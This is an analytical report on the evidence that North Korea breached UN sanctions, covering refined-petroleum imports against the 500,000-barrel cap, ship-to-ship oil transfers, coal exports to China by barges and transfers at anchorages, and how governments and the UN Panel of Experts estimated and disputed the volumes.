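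China told the Panel that a "serious lack of accuracy" in the information had made it very difficult to investigate. The Panel's summary of China's reply mentions no specific error. The Panel still recommended sanctions on the ship. It was the only Chinese ship among the 14 that the Panel wanted to blacklist, according to a 2020 Taipei Times report.

The Panel's published account contains some inaccuracies. It dates the South Korean tanker's earlier transfers to between July and mid-August in one place, and to 26 and 27 June and 16 August in another. It also gives the Yun Hong 8's home port as Zhongshan in Zhejiang province, but Zhongshan is in Guangdong, and the similarly named port in Zhejiang is Zhoushan. These look like clerical errors, but they could waste an investigator's time.

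The suppliers' papers contradict China's account of the transfers themselves. Two owners with no apparent connection to each other confirmed that they had fuelled this ship, and their papers covered both transfers that a government had photographed. The ship's name in the papers for 23 October did not match the photograph, but the papers were wrong.

China's complaint is stronger for the deliveries. The suppliers knew that their fuel had gone into the Yun Hong 8, but they could not prove from their papers that it reached Nampo. The Panel's evidence for that was the Member State's list of port calls and their timing. Seven of the nine transfers fell within the period the list covered, and after six of those the ship called at Nampo two to eight days later. Ten calls in nine months is one every 27 days, so a call would follow an unrelated transfer within eight days only about 30 per cent of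 the time. The match is therefore unlikely to be chance, although it is weaker evidence if most of the calls fell in the months of the transfers, or if two transfers served a single voyage.

The exception was the transfer on 31 August, about a month before the next recorded call. It has the weakest link to Nampo, but it is the only one of the South Korean tanker's transfers for which the Panel printed a photograph.

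China was also better placed than anyone else outside North Korea to resolve the matter. As the flag state, it could identify the owner, question the crew and check its port records for those dates. The Panel did not report receiving any such records.

### What company registers add

Registers are meant to show who owns a ship, but in this trade the Panel usually found a company that had existed for only a short time. The tanker Tianyou began delivering fuel to Nampo two months after a Hong Kong company bought it in May 2019. The bill of sale gave the price as "USD 200,000 (US one dollar)", and the Panel asked about the discrepancy. The buyer and the seller had both ceased to exist on the same day in November, before the Panel looked into them.

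Some brokers were no more helpful. The one who handled the sale of the New Regent swore in an affidavit that he had lost the buyer's contact details when he replaced his mobile phone.

The Panel got further with the Rui Hong 916, which made a night-time transfer with a North Korean tanker in May 2019 after someone had painted out one digit of its name. The Panel learned from the previous owner's sale documents that the ship had been the Taiyo Maru No. 2 and that a Japanese firm had bought it in January on behalf of a Hong Kong company. The Japanese firm said the ship then went to a yard in Fujian, China, for repairs and on to an "end buyer", a Mr Wang.

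Registers can also connect two ships in a photograph. In June 2019 a Member State photographed a transfer between the Vifine and the New Konk. Their owners had the same listed address, but the Panel warned that it might belong to a firm that provides addresses for many companies. Both ships also had the same owner, manager and operator until May 2019, which is stronger evidence of a link.

### Which facts the images supplied

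| Fact | Yuk Tung | Yun Hong 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The ships met | Government photograph | Government photographs and suppliers' papers |
| Identity of the receiving ship | Image comparison, tracking data and scrapping records | Databases, a radio reply and the Indian tanker's captain |
| Amount of fuel | Trade records | Suppliers' delivery records |
| Seller | Traders' cooperation | Shipowners' cooperation |
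| Final buyer | Not established | Not established |
| Arrival in North Korea | Not established | Member State information, supported by the timing |

In both cases, the UN Panel of Experts would not have known whom to ask without the images. Documents could not replace the images, because smugglers falsify documents. The papers of the Viet Tin 01, for example, gave Ulsan, in South Korea, as the destination for its cargo in February 2019. On 2 February, its AIS signal first gave Nampo as the next port, then changed to Kaohsiung an hour later. The Panel published a satellite image from 26 February, the day the tanker reached Nampo according to the Panel's report, but the image showed only a vessel of similar dimensions at the oil dock. Singapore, the tanker's last recorded port of call, supplied the size of the cargo, 5,108 barrels.

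Most of the companies that helped the Panel were sellers or former owners. Hin Leong and the owners of the two supply tankers needed banks, insurers and ports to keep dealing with them, so they had reason to clear their names. Golden Luxury and the Indian tanker's charterer did not answer. The evidence was therefore usually much better before the fuel changed ships than after.

Bank records can help the Panel trace a deal further, if it can get them. Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says* describes a case in which such records showed four Hong Kong companies paying a Taiwanese trader, Sino Global, $45 million for oil that went to North Korea between September 2019 and August 2020. When the Panel asked the Chinese authorities who ultimately owned the four companies, the authorities replied that they had found no involvement in North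 Korea-related activities.

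## How much oil did North Korea import?

From 2018 to 2023, governments repeatedly told the Security Council that North Korea had imported more refined petroleum than the annual cap of 500,000 barrels. They had counted tankers at North Korean ports, but they had not measured the cargoes. To turn ships into barrels, they used a simple formula:

barrels = the sum, over all deliveries, of deadweight tonnage × share laden × barrels per ton

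Satellite images supply only the list of deliveries. Deadweight tonnage, the total weight a ship can carry, comes from ship registers. The estimates assume the share laden because nobody measured how full most of the tankers were. The last term depends on the type of fuel, which the images cannot show, so the estimates use an average.

Even the register figures can be wrong. The American government's list for 2018 gave the tanker Chon Ma San a deadweight tonnage of 2,750, while a list for 2023 gave it 3,566, about 30 per cent more. Deadweight tonnage includes the ship's own fuel, stores, ballast and crew as well as its cargo, so the estimates count a tanker as full when its cargo reaches 90 per cent of that figure.

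The American government explained to the 1718 Committee why it counted a tanker at Nampo's oil terminal as a delivery. Some tankers there tie up to buoys offshore and pump their cargo into an underwater pipeline, which leads to storage tanks, a rail depot and a filling station for lorries. A tanker at an unloading buoy is probably delivering oil, but one anchored nearby may be waiting for a buoy.

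### The 46 deliveries of early 2023

The best-documented estimate covers 1 January to 1 May 2023. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) received it from an unnamed Member State, which had identified 25 North Korean-flagged tankers making 46 deliveries, 39 of them to Nampo. If the tankers were 90 per cent laden, they would have delivered 781,497 barrels, assuming 7.5 barrels per ton.

Dividing that total by 0.9 and then by 7.5 gives the tankers' combined capacity, about 115,800 tons, or 2,500 tons per delivery. Full tankers would have carried about 868,000 barrels, so the deliveries exceeded the cap only if the tankers were on average more than about 58 per cent full. At 60 per cent full, they would have delivered 521,000 barrels, just over the cap, and at 30 per cent, 260,000 barrels, about half the cap.

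The Panel printed an image and a capacity for each ship, so readers can check the sum. It printed 57 dated images for the 46 deliveries, and several ships appear twice within a few days. The Un Hung, for example, was in port on 19 April and again on 24 April. The Member State must therefore have treated some pairs of images as one visit. This is cautious, since counting every image as a delivery would give about 970,000 barrels at 90 per cent laden, but it means even the number of deliveries is partly a judgement.

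The Panel's main text gives 2 April as the date when imports passed the cap in the 90 per cent scenario, but its annex gives mid-March. The list of ships fits the April date much better. Even if every image is counted, the listed ships could have brought at most 390,000 barrels by 15 March. The total could not have passed 500,000 until around 30 March, when the largest ship on the list, the Nam Dae Bong, appeared in port.

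A second Member State estimated that North Korea had smuggled in about 80,000 tons in the first quarter of 2023, or 638,400 barrels at the Committee's rate of 7.98 barrels per ton. The ships identified by the first Member State could have carried only about 75,000 tons by the end of March if they were 90 per cent laden. The second government may have known of other ships or assumed fuller ones. The Panel did not explain the method behind the second estimate, so it only weakly confirms the first.

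### Did the count include legal fuel?

Suppliers declared 157,863 barrels to the Committee for January to April 2023, or 31.6 per cent of the cap. Two of the Panel's experts objected that the Panel could not separate these legal deliveries from the illegal ones, and that both governments' figures were only estimates.

The smuggled quantity is uncertain because it depends on how the declared fuel arrived. In the 90 per cent scenario, if the declared fuel arrived in the 46 deliveries, about 624,000 barrels were smuggled. If it came some other way, such as by rail, all 781,497 barrels were smuggled.

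But the objection does little to show that imports stayed within the cap, which applies to all refined petroleum, declared or not. If the tankers brought all the fuel, they needed an average load of 58 per cent to reach the cap. If the declared fuel came separately, they needed to bring only another 342,000 barrels, which would have taken an average load of 39 per cent.

Some of the 46 deliveries are also hard to explain as legal trade, because nine of the 25 tankers were on the UN sanctions list. The listing barred them from foreign ports, and the ban on ship-to-ship transfers meant they could not legally load at sea either.

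The UN Panel of Experts argued in 2020 that the resolution permits only deliveries that suppliers have declared, whether or not the total has reached the cap. On that reading, every undeclared cargo is a violation, and nobody needs to estimate the total to prove a violation. Two experts thought this read too much into the resolution.

### How full were the tankers?

Governments usually gave the Committee low, middle and high scenarios, which from 2018 to 2020 assumed that the tankers were one-third, half or 90 per cent full. One Member State said that a North Korean tanker was very unlikely to return less than one-third full, because the voyage would not be worth the fuel. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on incentives rather than measured loads.

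The Panel's investigations of individual cargoes give some idea of the real loads. In March 2023 the tanker Midas transferred diesel to a ship called the Shundlli, which sailed on towards North Korea. A Member State presumed that the Shundlli then passed 1,800 tons to the North Korean tanker Kum Ryong 3. That is 90 per cent of the Kum Ryong 3's deadweight of 1,998 tons, and roughly the amount on the Midas's invoice. But the owner of the Midas said that the Shundlli had received only 1,000 tons, which is about half of the Kum Ryong 3's deadweight.

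The Nam Dae Bong, formerly the Diamond 8, may have carried much less than the 90 per cent scenario assumes. The Panel concluded that it had met the tanker Ever Glory in February 2023, and the Ever Glory's owner said its ship had delivered 4,000 tons on the dates of the meeting. That is 43 per cent of the Nam Dae Bong's deadweight of 9,273 tons. The Member State's estimate for the ship is 62,593 barrels, but 4,000 tons is only about 30,000 barrels. The transfers to the Yun Hong 8 in 2019 averaged about 42 per cent of that ship's deadweight.

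These figures are for single transfers, and a tanker can collect several before returning to port. The UN Panel of Experts reported that the North Korean tanker Saebyol met two small vessels on the same day in December 2019, and took this as a sign that tankers were filling up from more than one vessel. The American government also submitted images of three tankers at Nampo in the summer of 2018 and described the tankers as fully loaded, but it had chosen these three from 148 deliveries.

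The documented loads therefore support a range of roughly 40 to 90 per cent. One-third is a sensible lower limit, and 90 per cent is more plausible as an upper limit than as the most likely figure.

### Tons or barrels?

For the first three years of the cap, the Committee could not agree on how much fuel suppliers had declared. According to German Practice in International Law's *Germany accuses Russia and China*, only Russia and China notified the Committee of exports, and both used metric tons. Resolution 2397 sets the cap in barrels but gives no conversion rate for refined products. A barrel measures volume, so a ton of a light fuel such as gasoline fills more barrels than a ton of heavy fuel oil. Without an agreed rate, the Committee could not tell when declared deliveries had reached the alert levels of 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap.

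Russia declared 30,886.328 tons for 2019 up to the end of November, and China declared 22,739.24 tons for the full year, a total of 53,625.568 tons. The table converts this total at three rates.

| Barrels per ton | Where the rate comes from | Declared barrels, 2019 | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.62 | The crude oil ceiling in resolution 2397 (4 million barrels, or 525,000 tons) | 408,576 | 81.7% |
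| 7.98 | The Committee's later rate for unspecified products | 427,932 | 85.6% |
| 8.0 | An industry average that the Panel quoted | 429,005 | 85.8% |

The highest and lowest results are about 20,400 barrels apart, roughly a third of the Yuk Tung's single illegal cargo in 2018. At all three rates, declared deliveries passed the first alert level but not the second. The type of fuel matters more, since the Panel's approximate rates run from 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for gasoline. The 2019 deliveries would have used 69 per cent of the cap and triggered no alert if they had all been fuel oil, but just over 90 per cent, triggering two alerts, if they had all been gasoline.

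In July 2020, 43 governments converted that year's declared tons at about 7.98 barrels per ton. Russia and China replied that the conversion had no proper basis because the Committee had not agreed on one. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2021), the Committee's chair, German ambassador Christoph Heusgen, took the question to the full Security Council on 17 November, and the Committee reached an agreement in January 2021.

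According to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate*, the Committee set separate conversion rates for five types of petroleum product, and a "product basket" rate of 7.98 barrels per ton for deliveries where the supplier does not name the fuel. It also applied the rates to past Russian and Chinese declarations.

Agreement on the rates made the official count clearer but did not help measure smuggled fuel. Governments' estimates were still not standardised, since the Member State that counted the 46 deliveries in 2023 still used a rate of 7.5. A rate of 7.98 would have raised its total by about 6 per cent and lowered the average load needed to exceed the cap from 58 to 54 per cent.

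### The estimates from 2018 to 2023

The American government sent the Panel its first list, of 89 port calls between January and May, on 6 July 2018. The Americans said that imports would have passed the cap even if each tanker had been only one-third full, but this depended on the rate they used to convert tons to barrels. One-third of the ships' capacity was 65,783 tons, which they converted at 7.7 barrels per ton to get 506,529 barrels. At 7.5 barrels per ton, the total would have been about 493,000, just under the cap. By 18 August, the American count had risen to 148 deliveries, which would have brought in almost six times the cap if the tankers had been full.

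The largest totals were for 2019. According to the UN Panel of Experts, the United States and 25 other countries judged that imports had passed the cap in the first four months of the year. By the end of October, the United States had counted 221 deliveries, including 64 by foreign-flagged tankers that sailed directly to North Korean ports.

Deliveries fell when North Korea closed its borders in early 2020, but larger ships at first kept the volume of oil from falling. The 43 governments counted 56 deliveries in the first five months of 2020, as many as in the first three months of 2019. In the 90 per cent scenario, the average delivery rose from about 15,000 barrels in early 2018 to almost 29,000 in early 2020. The Diamond 8 could carry about eight times as much as the Saebyol, one of North Korea's busiest tankers. NK Pro's *North Korea imported up to eight times its legal fuel limit* reports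 at least 121 shipments by the end of September. The UN Panel of Experts (2021), citing a Member State's calculations, put imports over those nine months at several times the cap.

The sharp fall came in 2021. Global Trade Review describes a submission by ten governments that listed only 18 deliveries, totaling at most 323,000 barrels. Counting ships still waiting to unload raised the maximum to 526,000. NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports* describes wider support for a similar figure of at least 525,000 barrels.

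Trade then recovered. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* reports 45 deliveries from January to August 2022. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports at least 87 from January to 15 September 2023.

In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The fifth column shows how full the average tanker had to be for these deliveries alone to exceed the cap.

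| Period | Deliveries | Barrels, one-third laden | Barrels, 90% laden | Average load needed to pass the cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2018 | 89 | 506,529 | 1,367,629 | about 33% | United States, in UN Panel of Experts |
| January–18 August 2018 | 148 | about 1.1 million | almost 3 million | about 15% | United States, in UN Panel of Experts |
| January–October 2019 | 221 | almost 1.5 million | almost 4 million | about 11% | United States, in UN Panel of Experts |
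| January–May 2020 | 56 | nearly 600,000 | over 1.6 million | about 28% | 43 governments, in UN Panel of Experts |
| January–September 2020 | at least 121 | about 1.5 million | up to 4 million | about 11% | NK Pro |
| 2021, ships seen delivering | 18 | about 120,000 | 323,000 | not possible | Global Trade Review |
| 2021, with waiting ships | not given | about 195,000 | 526,000 | about 86% | Global Trade Review |
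| January–August 2022 | 45 | about 295,000 | nearly 800,000 | about 56% | Global Trade Review |
| January–1 May 2023 | 46 | about 289,000 | 781,497 | about 58% | UN Panel of Experts |
| January–15 September 2023 | at least 87 | about 555,000 | up to 1.5 million | about 30% | NK News |

The rows for 2022 and September 2023 assume the published totals are for tankers 90 per cent laden. That assumption fits the average of about 17,000 barrels per delivery in the Member State's list for early 2023.

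The number of governments endorsing the estimates grew from 26 in 2019 to 55 for 2023. This shows wide political support, but it adds less evidence than it might seem to, because most of the signatories were probably endorsing a count that somebody else had made. The Panel noted that the 43 governments had compiled their 2020 data in the same way as one Member State's earlier reports.

### What Russia and China objected to

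Russia's first objection, in July 2018, was that suppliers' declared exports had not reached the cap, so there were no grounds to stop further exports. By that reasoning, smuggled oil would never count toward the cap, because smugglers do not declare their cargoes.

Russia made a better argument on 21 September, when it called the American information "fragmentary", said that computer modelling was not enough to justify halting all exports, and asked for a full investigation by the UN Panel of Experts. The Americans had listed 148 deliveries, but their evidence as reproduced by the Panel included only ten images and storyboards. Three of the storyboards each followed a tanker from port to a transfer at sea and back. They showed convincingly how the trade worked, but other governments had to take most of the listed deliveries on trust.

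The Panel's March 2019 report was inconsistent. Its summary described North Korea as flouting the petroleum cap, but four pages later the Panel wrote that it "lacks the definitive evidence to conclude that the cap has been breached". The second statement was more careful, because the Panel had proved individual transfers, including the Yuk Tung's, but had not independently confirmed how many deliveries there were or how much oil each one carried.

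China's main objection, in July 2020, was that the 43 governments had not given an accurate amount for each shipment. It said that using estimates to find a breach was "neither scientific nor prudent". Russia said that the report did not contain verifiable information or enough solid imagery. The United States replied that its images were "robust in their quality and quantity" and clearly showed a breach.

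China was right that nobody had measured each cargo, but a credible minimum above 500,000 barrels is enough to show that imports exceeded that figure. To rebut the finding for 2020, China would have had to argue that the tankers were on average much less than one-third full, or that many of the visits were not deliveries. The Panel's account of China's reply includes neither argument.

The complaint about missing images also weakened over time. In 2023 the Panel could print dated images for all 25 tankers, although their cargoes were as uncertain as before.

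Russia and China also had a direct interest in the outcome. The Americans and their allies wanted the Committee to declare the cap broken and stop all further deliveries for the year. That would have halted legal exports from Russia and China, the only declared suppliers, without changing the rules for smugglers. The Committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China's objections blocked the cut-off.

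### Which breaches survive cautious assumptions?

A demanding test assumes that every tanker was only one-third full and carried heavy fuel oil, which has 6.4 barrels per ton. Assuming heavy fuel oil is more cautious than the evidence requires, since the invoices and receipts in the Panel's cases mostly describe diesel, which has about 7.5 barrels per ton.

North Korea would still have breached the cap in 2018, because the 148 deliveries would have brought in more than 900,000 barrels. That figure may include some domestic shipments, since a tanker arriving at one North Korean port may have loaded at another. The Sam Ma 2's three calls on the east coast in April 2018, two at Chongjin and one at Hamhung, could have been domestic distribution. Ports other than Nampo accounted for 18 of the first 89 calls and about 18 per cent of the capacity. If the same was true of the later calls, excluding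 every call outside Nampo would still leave about 750,000 barrels.

The case for 2019 is stronger. The 221 deliveries would have brought in roughly 1.2 million barrels on the same assumptions. Foreign-flagged tankers alone could have carried 560,000 barrels under the Americans' one-third scenario. The 2020 total by September is similar to the 2019 total, but it depends on a published figure of "up to" eight times the cap.

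The estimate for 2023 falls just above or just below the cap, depending on the type of fuel. If the ships were one-third full, the 87 deliveries made by mid-September would have brought in about 555,000 barrels at 7.5 barrels per ton, but only about 474,000 if all of it was heavy fuel oil. A breach is very likely, because the invoices and ordinary commercial sense both suggest that the ships carried diesel and were more than one-third full.

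The conclusion that North Korea breached the cap in 2022 depends on the tankers being more than half full. They probably were, and a Member State separately estimated that smugglers brought in 70,000 tons, or 558,600 barrels, in the first quarter alone. But the evidence is weaker than the governments' confident language suggested.

The evidence for 2021 does not show that North Korea breached the cap. The governments' total passed the cap only if the tankers were about 86 per cent full and those still waiting eventually unloaded. Declared fuel might have made up some of the difference, but that count changed too. NK Pro gave an official total of just over 38,000 barrels when the Panel was drafting its report, while Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied* later gave 91,909 from China alone. Together, that later figure and the 18 observed deliveries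 come to about 415,000 barrels if the tankers were 90 per cent full, which is still below the cap.

All these tests assume that the list of port calls is accurate, and most of the lists came from governments that wanted tougher enforcement. An independent check would have to start from something other than ships. *UPDATED ESTIMATES OF REFINED PRODUCT SUPPLY AND DEMAND IN THE DPRK* (von Hippel and Hayes, 2020) estimates how much of each fuel the country used from 2010 to 2020 and infers the supply needed to meet that demand. This method avoids having to guess how full the tankers were, but it requires assumptions about North Korean lorries, farms and generators. Even if about two-thirds of the deliveries listed for 2019 were mistaken, the remaining deliveries would still have reached the cap with tankers of average size that were one-third full.

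### Russian fuel since 2024

In March 2024, the month of the Russian veto, North Korean tankers began openly collecting fuel from Vostochny, a port in Russia's Far East. In May, the White House said Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March alone, a third of the annual cap.

The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit research group, worked with the BBC to count the visits from satellite images. In November 2024 they reported that more than a dozen North Korean tankers had visited the terminal 43 times in eight months, and estimated that the ships had collected over a million barrels. That is about 23,000 barrels per visit, or roughly 3,100 tons of diesel.

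Unlike most of the earlier estimates, this one is backed by some evidence of how full the tankers were. Images taken at sea showed how high they sat in the water, which suggested that they arrived empty and left almost full. If the figure of a million barrels assumes ships 90 per cent full, an average load of 45 per cent would have been enough to pass the cap. The evidence for a breach is therefore better for 2024 than for 2022, although the UN no longer had a panel to examine it when the count was published.

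The route also changed what investigators had to prove, because a tanker that loads at a Russian terminal does not need to meet a foreign ship at sea. There may be no transfer to photograph and no broker to trace. The cap and the duty to declare deliveries still apply, and Russia, as the supplier, has the loading records.

It is less clear how much fuel Russia could spare in 2026, after Ukrainian drones had damaged its refineries. According to MarineLink's *Russia Imports Petroleum Products From South Korea to Ease Fuel Crises* (2026), Russia banned exports of diesel and gasoline, and a Ukrainian official put its fuel imports through South Korean ports at over 176,000 tons for July and August combined. The ban may not have stopped deliveries to North Korea, since earlier Russian bans exempted fuel supplied under intergovernmental agreements. The quantities are also small for Russia, since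 North Korea's entire annual cap is about 63,000 tons, just over a third of what Russia reportedly bought through South Korea in those two months.

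## How did North Korean coal reach China, and why was the evidence disputed?

Coal is easier to see from above than oil because it lies in dark piles on the quay and in holds that are often open. The law is also simpler because the coal ban has no quota. Governments still disputed the evidence. Most of it pointed to Chinese barges and ports, and much of it came from governments that the Panel did not name.

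### How much coal left in 2019

A Member State told the UN Panel of Experts that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tons of coal between January and August 2019, worth $370 million at an assumed price of $100 a ton. Exports rose from 928,000 tons in the first four months to at least 2.7 million in the next four. The Panel found none of this coal in international trade statistics, which recorded about $331 million in total North Korean exports for 2018.

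The Member State estimated that North Korean cargo ships carried 2.8 million tons of coal, about three-quarters of the total, to anchorages off the Chinese coast and transferred it to local Chinese barges. At least another 540,000 tons went directly, in barges that sailed from China to North Korean ports and back. Some of the remaining 360,000 tons or so may have gone in larger foreign bulk carriers. The Panel described this as a new practice and said such ships could carry two or three times as much as the North Korean vessels that supplied them.

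### The anchorages and the floating cranes

In 2018 and early 2019, North Korean ships transferred much of their coal in the Gulf of Tonkin, between Vietnam and southern China. During 2019 they moved most of these transfers to the waters off Ningbo-Zhoushan and Lianyungang, which are much closer to North Korea. The Panel thought the shorter voyages made the trade cheaper and exposed the ships to less scrutiny.

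Two of the Member State's photographs show the new anchorages. Nichols (2020), reporting for Reuters, described eight North Korean ships anchored off Ningbo-Zhoushan on 10 October 2019, several of them carrying coal, and ten near Lianyungang on 15 September. Other photographs show floating cranes at work beside the ships. Moving coal from one ship's hold to another takes longer than pumping oil through a hose, and it requires bulky equipment that is easy to see from above.

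The Panel took the number of ships at anchor as a sign of how many transfers were under way. Some of those ships may only have been waiting, but the numbers fit the Member State's estimate. Moving 2.8 million tons in eight months requires about 11,500 tons a day. If a typical North Korean ship carried 5,000 tons, two or three had to unload each day. If each stayed for about eight days, 18 ships would be at the anchorages at any time. Eight days is close to the week that the Jin Hung 9 had to spare in April 2020. The two photographs date from different months, and the Member State may have chosen busy days, so the match shows only that the estimate is plausible.

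A commercial satellite image that The Diplomat published shows the Jin Hung 9's transfer to the Yun Zhou 9 in September 2019. The Yun Zhou 9, a Chinese ship, sits high in the water with its holds open. The Jin Hung 9 lies along one side, with a floating platform for moving cargo between the two ships. On the other side, a second North Korean cargo ship, the Ever Glory (not the tanker of that name), is manoeuvring towards another platform. An earlier image had shown the Ever Glory loading coal at Taean, a river port south of Pyongyang, on 24 August. Somebody had to coordinate the two North Korean ships, the two platforms and the buyer's large vessel, but The Diplomat could not establish who it was.

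### Following barges up the Yangtze

The direct trade began in May 2019, when barges of Chinese origin started loading coal at Nampo and Taean. By the end of August, the Member State had counted 47 shipments, averaging about 11,500 tons each, to three ports in Hangzhou Bay, south of Shanghai. It identified at least 37 barges between May and September, so most probably made only one or two trips.

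Analysts recognised the barges by their low superstructures and uncovered holds. The barges were more than 100 metres long and had their own engines, and North Korea was not known to own any like them. The Member State judged that they were almost certainly Chinese-owned and operated. They had MMSIs but no IMO numbers, which made them harder to trace.

The Xin Da Hai is the best-documented barge because the Panel had its name and MMSI. A track from Windward shows it sailing to Nampo in June 2019. Nobody received its AIS signal from 1 July onward, but the Member State's images show it loading coal at Nampo on 18 July, sailing on the Yangtze on 29 July and then lying at a coal pier on the river after unloading. The route in the government's July images is similar to the June track from Windward's commercial database.

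The Panel identified most of the other barges by letter rather than by name. On 19 July, barge A loaded at Taean while barge B lay outside the Nampo lock gate, already full. On 3 August, both were anchored on the Yangtze with coal on board. Barge E loaded at Taean on 3 October and unloaded six days later.

The evidence is stronger when the interval is shorter. The mouth of the Yangtze is roughly 500 nautical miles from Nampo, or about two and a half days at 8 knots, so barge E had little time to do anything except sail there and unload. Barges A and B had 15 days, long enough to deliver one cargo and collect another. The images cannot rule this out, although it is hard to see why a barge would exchange one load of coal for another.

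A bigger problem is that many similar barges work on the Yangtze, and the Panel did not explain how the Member State had matched each one to a barge seen in North Korea. The Panel had better evidence for a vessel it called barge alpha, including close-up photographs from the voyage. The barge entered the Taedong with empty holds on 22 October, and a week later it was near Nampo with coal visible in the holds.

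### What the Panel checked itself

The Panel could not verify the figure of 3.7 million tons, but it used Planet Labs images to examine the ports of Nampo and Songnim, which lies further up the Taedong, in November and December 2019. On the 29 days with usable images of Songnim, it counted at least 17 ships in dock and about 17 at anchor, all with coal visible in the hold. Adding its count for Nampo gives about 137 coal ships in two months.

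At the Member State's average rate for January to August, North Korea would have exported about 925,000 tons of coal in two months. That is about 6,750 tons for each of the 137 ships, a reasonable load for a mix of small cargo ships and larger barges. The Panel must have missed some ships on cloudy days, but it may also have counted others twice, once at each port, because a ship leaving Songnim passes Nampo on its way to the sea.

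The Panel's images therefore support the scale of the Member State's estimate, but they do not confirm the total because they cover later months. They also do not show where the ships went. RUSI's *The Phantom Fleet*, a separate independent study, concluded that a large fleet of North Korean cargo ships was still delivering coal to China in what appeared to be a coordinated operation.

### The Fu Xing 12

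In June 2019, a Ms Liu of Zhoushan bought the bulk carrier Fu Xing 12 at a public auction in China. The ship was supposed to be scrapped. The UN Panel of Experts reported that it had an advertised book price of 5.5 million yuan but sold for 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), which the Panel called disproportionate. A buyer who wanted only the steel would probably not have paid three times the book price, but a book price is an accounting figure, so this is weak evidence of what the buyer intended.

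The ship went into dry dock near Ningbo in July. On or around 14 August, it left for North Korea as the Pu Zhou, under the flag of Sierra Leone. A shipping database still listed the Fu Xing 12 as broken up, so a bank or port official who checked that name would have concluded that the ship no longer existed.

Over the next three months, the ship changed its name, call sign and MMSI several times. It sailed into Sinchang, on the east coast, and an image shows it at Nampo in October. On 9 November it left Nampo with coal as the Chinese-flagged Hua Hai, while broadcasting an MMSI associated with another name, the Su Tong Hai. It delivered the coal to Ningbo on 13 November. The voyage is about 550 nautical miles, so four days is consistent with a slow direct passage.

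The Panel counted four names for the ship: Fu Xing 12, Pu Zhou, Su Ri Bong and Hua Hai. It treated Hua Hai and Su Tong Hai as one identity. The ship used the flags of China, North Korea and Sierra Leone and carried two AIS sets. A crew with two sets can switch one off and the other on, so that one ship seems to disappear from a tracking database and a different one seems to appear.

Windward's tracks and images from a Member State and Planet Labs provide good evidence of the voyage, but the evidence of who owned the ship is much weaker. A database listed the owner as Honour Sail Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company incorporated two months before the auction, but the Panel did not establish how the ship passed from Ms Liu to that company. The Member State judged that North Korea had acquired the ship, an acquisition that UN resolutions forbid, and Windward later listed it as the North Korean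 vessel Su Ri Bong. China replied that it was coordinating with the relevant authorities to investigate.

### What China disputed

China's most informative reply about barges concerned sand. A Member State had reported more than 100 illegal shipments of North Korean sand since May 2019, totaling at least a million tons, and said that more than 92 barges had loaded from dredgers near the port of Haeju in May alone. The Panel used a commercial platform to follow barges along this route, and gave China a list of names, MMSIs and numbers of voyages. China said that it attached great importance to these clues but could not trace the voyages or confirm that the sand had reached Chinese ports. This is hard to accept at face value, since the Panel had traced the route without Chinese port records.

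China had a better argument about fishing boats suspected of buying North Korean permits. It pointed out that some of the names it had received were incomplete, because Chinese vessels must display a five-digit number as well as a name. It also noted that smugglers use false identities. A similar objection applies to the coal barges that the Panel identified only by letters. Nobody who had only the published report, including a Chinese port official, could look them up.

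In April 2020, Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a more serious allegation by an unnamed Security Council diplomat, that Chinese warships had repeatedly received real-time warnings about suspect vessels entering Chinese waters. According to Nichols, the ministry replied that China had always met its obligations, and that the information in the Panel's report came from "a member state" and was "not the opinion of the expert group".

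The ministry was right about where the tonnages and anchorage photographs came from. But the Panel itself also reported that illegal coal exports had increased in 2019, that barges had carried millions of tons of banned goods, and that North Korea was using the Lianyungang anchorage for coal transfers. The ministry's reply also left open the main question of whether North Korean ships had been in Chinese waters. The photographs showed 18 of them there on two known dates, which China could have checked.

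Some members of the Panel had doubts too. In five footnotes to the sections on coal and sand, an unnamed "couple of experts" wrote that the information could be further corroborated. All five concern trade with China. Three are about sand, and the other two are attached to the estimate that 2.8 million tons of coal went to Chinese barges and to the account of the 47 direct shipments. The report gives the total of 3.7 million tons without a destination and without such a footnote.

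That pattern suggests that the experts may have been protecting China, and Kleine-Ahlbrandt's account of the national pressure on members makes this more likely. But they may simply have wanted better evidence. They added no footnotes to the individual voyages of the Xin Da Hai and the lettered barges, which also implicated China but were supported by images. They asked for more evidence mainly where the Panel had passed on a government's totals. For the 2.8 million tons in particular, the request was reasonable, whatever the motive.

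### What can an image of a coal ship prove?

A sharp satellite image can show a particular ship with an open hold at a known place and time. Two images can also show a change, such as a barge entering a river empty and leaving full. The origin of coal at Nampo, Taean or Songnim is seldom in doubt, because the only sanctions exemption for foreign coal applies to Rajin, on the other side of the country.

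A single satellite image may not show whether a ship is loading or unloading coal, because in both cases the ship sits beside a pile of coal with its hatches open. It also does not show where the ship is going. On 14 December 2025, the North Korean cargo ship Unson 7 sank in Chinese waters after hitting a Chinese fishing boat. *North Korean Cargo Ship Carrying Coal Sinks in China* (Kim, 2026) cites International Maritime Organization casualty records, which say the ship was carrying 4,600 tons of coal and was supposedly sailing from North Korea's west coast to its east coast. An image of the ship loading could not have shown whether this was a legal domestic voyage. The accident left a record of the cargo and of the ship's presence off China, but not of the buyer.

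No image shows who owned the coal or whether customs officers cleared it. The coal could have entered China without appearing in the trade statistics as North Korean if importers avoided customs or declared another country of origin. The use of floating cranes and river piers implies that local businesses took part, but it does not prove that they or officials knew where the coal came from.

Some of the shipping papers were false. Papers for the Vietnamese-flagged Phuong Linh 269 described its cargo as Vietnamese coal, but a Member State's satellite images cast doubt on them. The images showed the ship beside a North Korean vessel in the Gulf of Tonkin on 21 September 2018 and docked near the Chinese port of Qisha three days later. Another cargo, from the North Korean ship Wise Honest, came with three certificates of origin, one of which described it as "Indonesian coal". Only Indonesia could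 verify that certificate, and it confirmed to the UN Panel of Experts that the document was not authentic.

### Foreign ships in North Korean ports, 2024 to 2026

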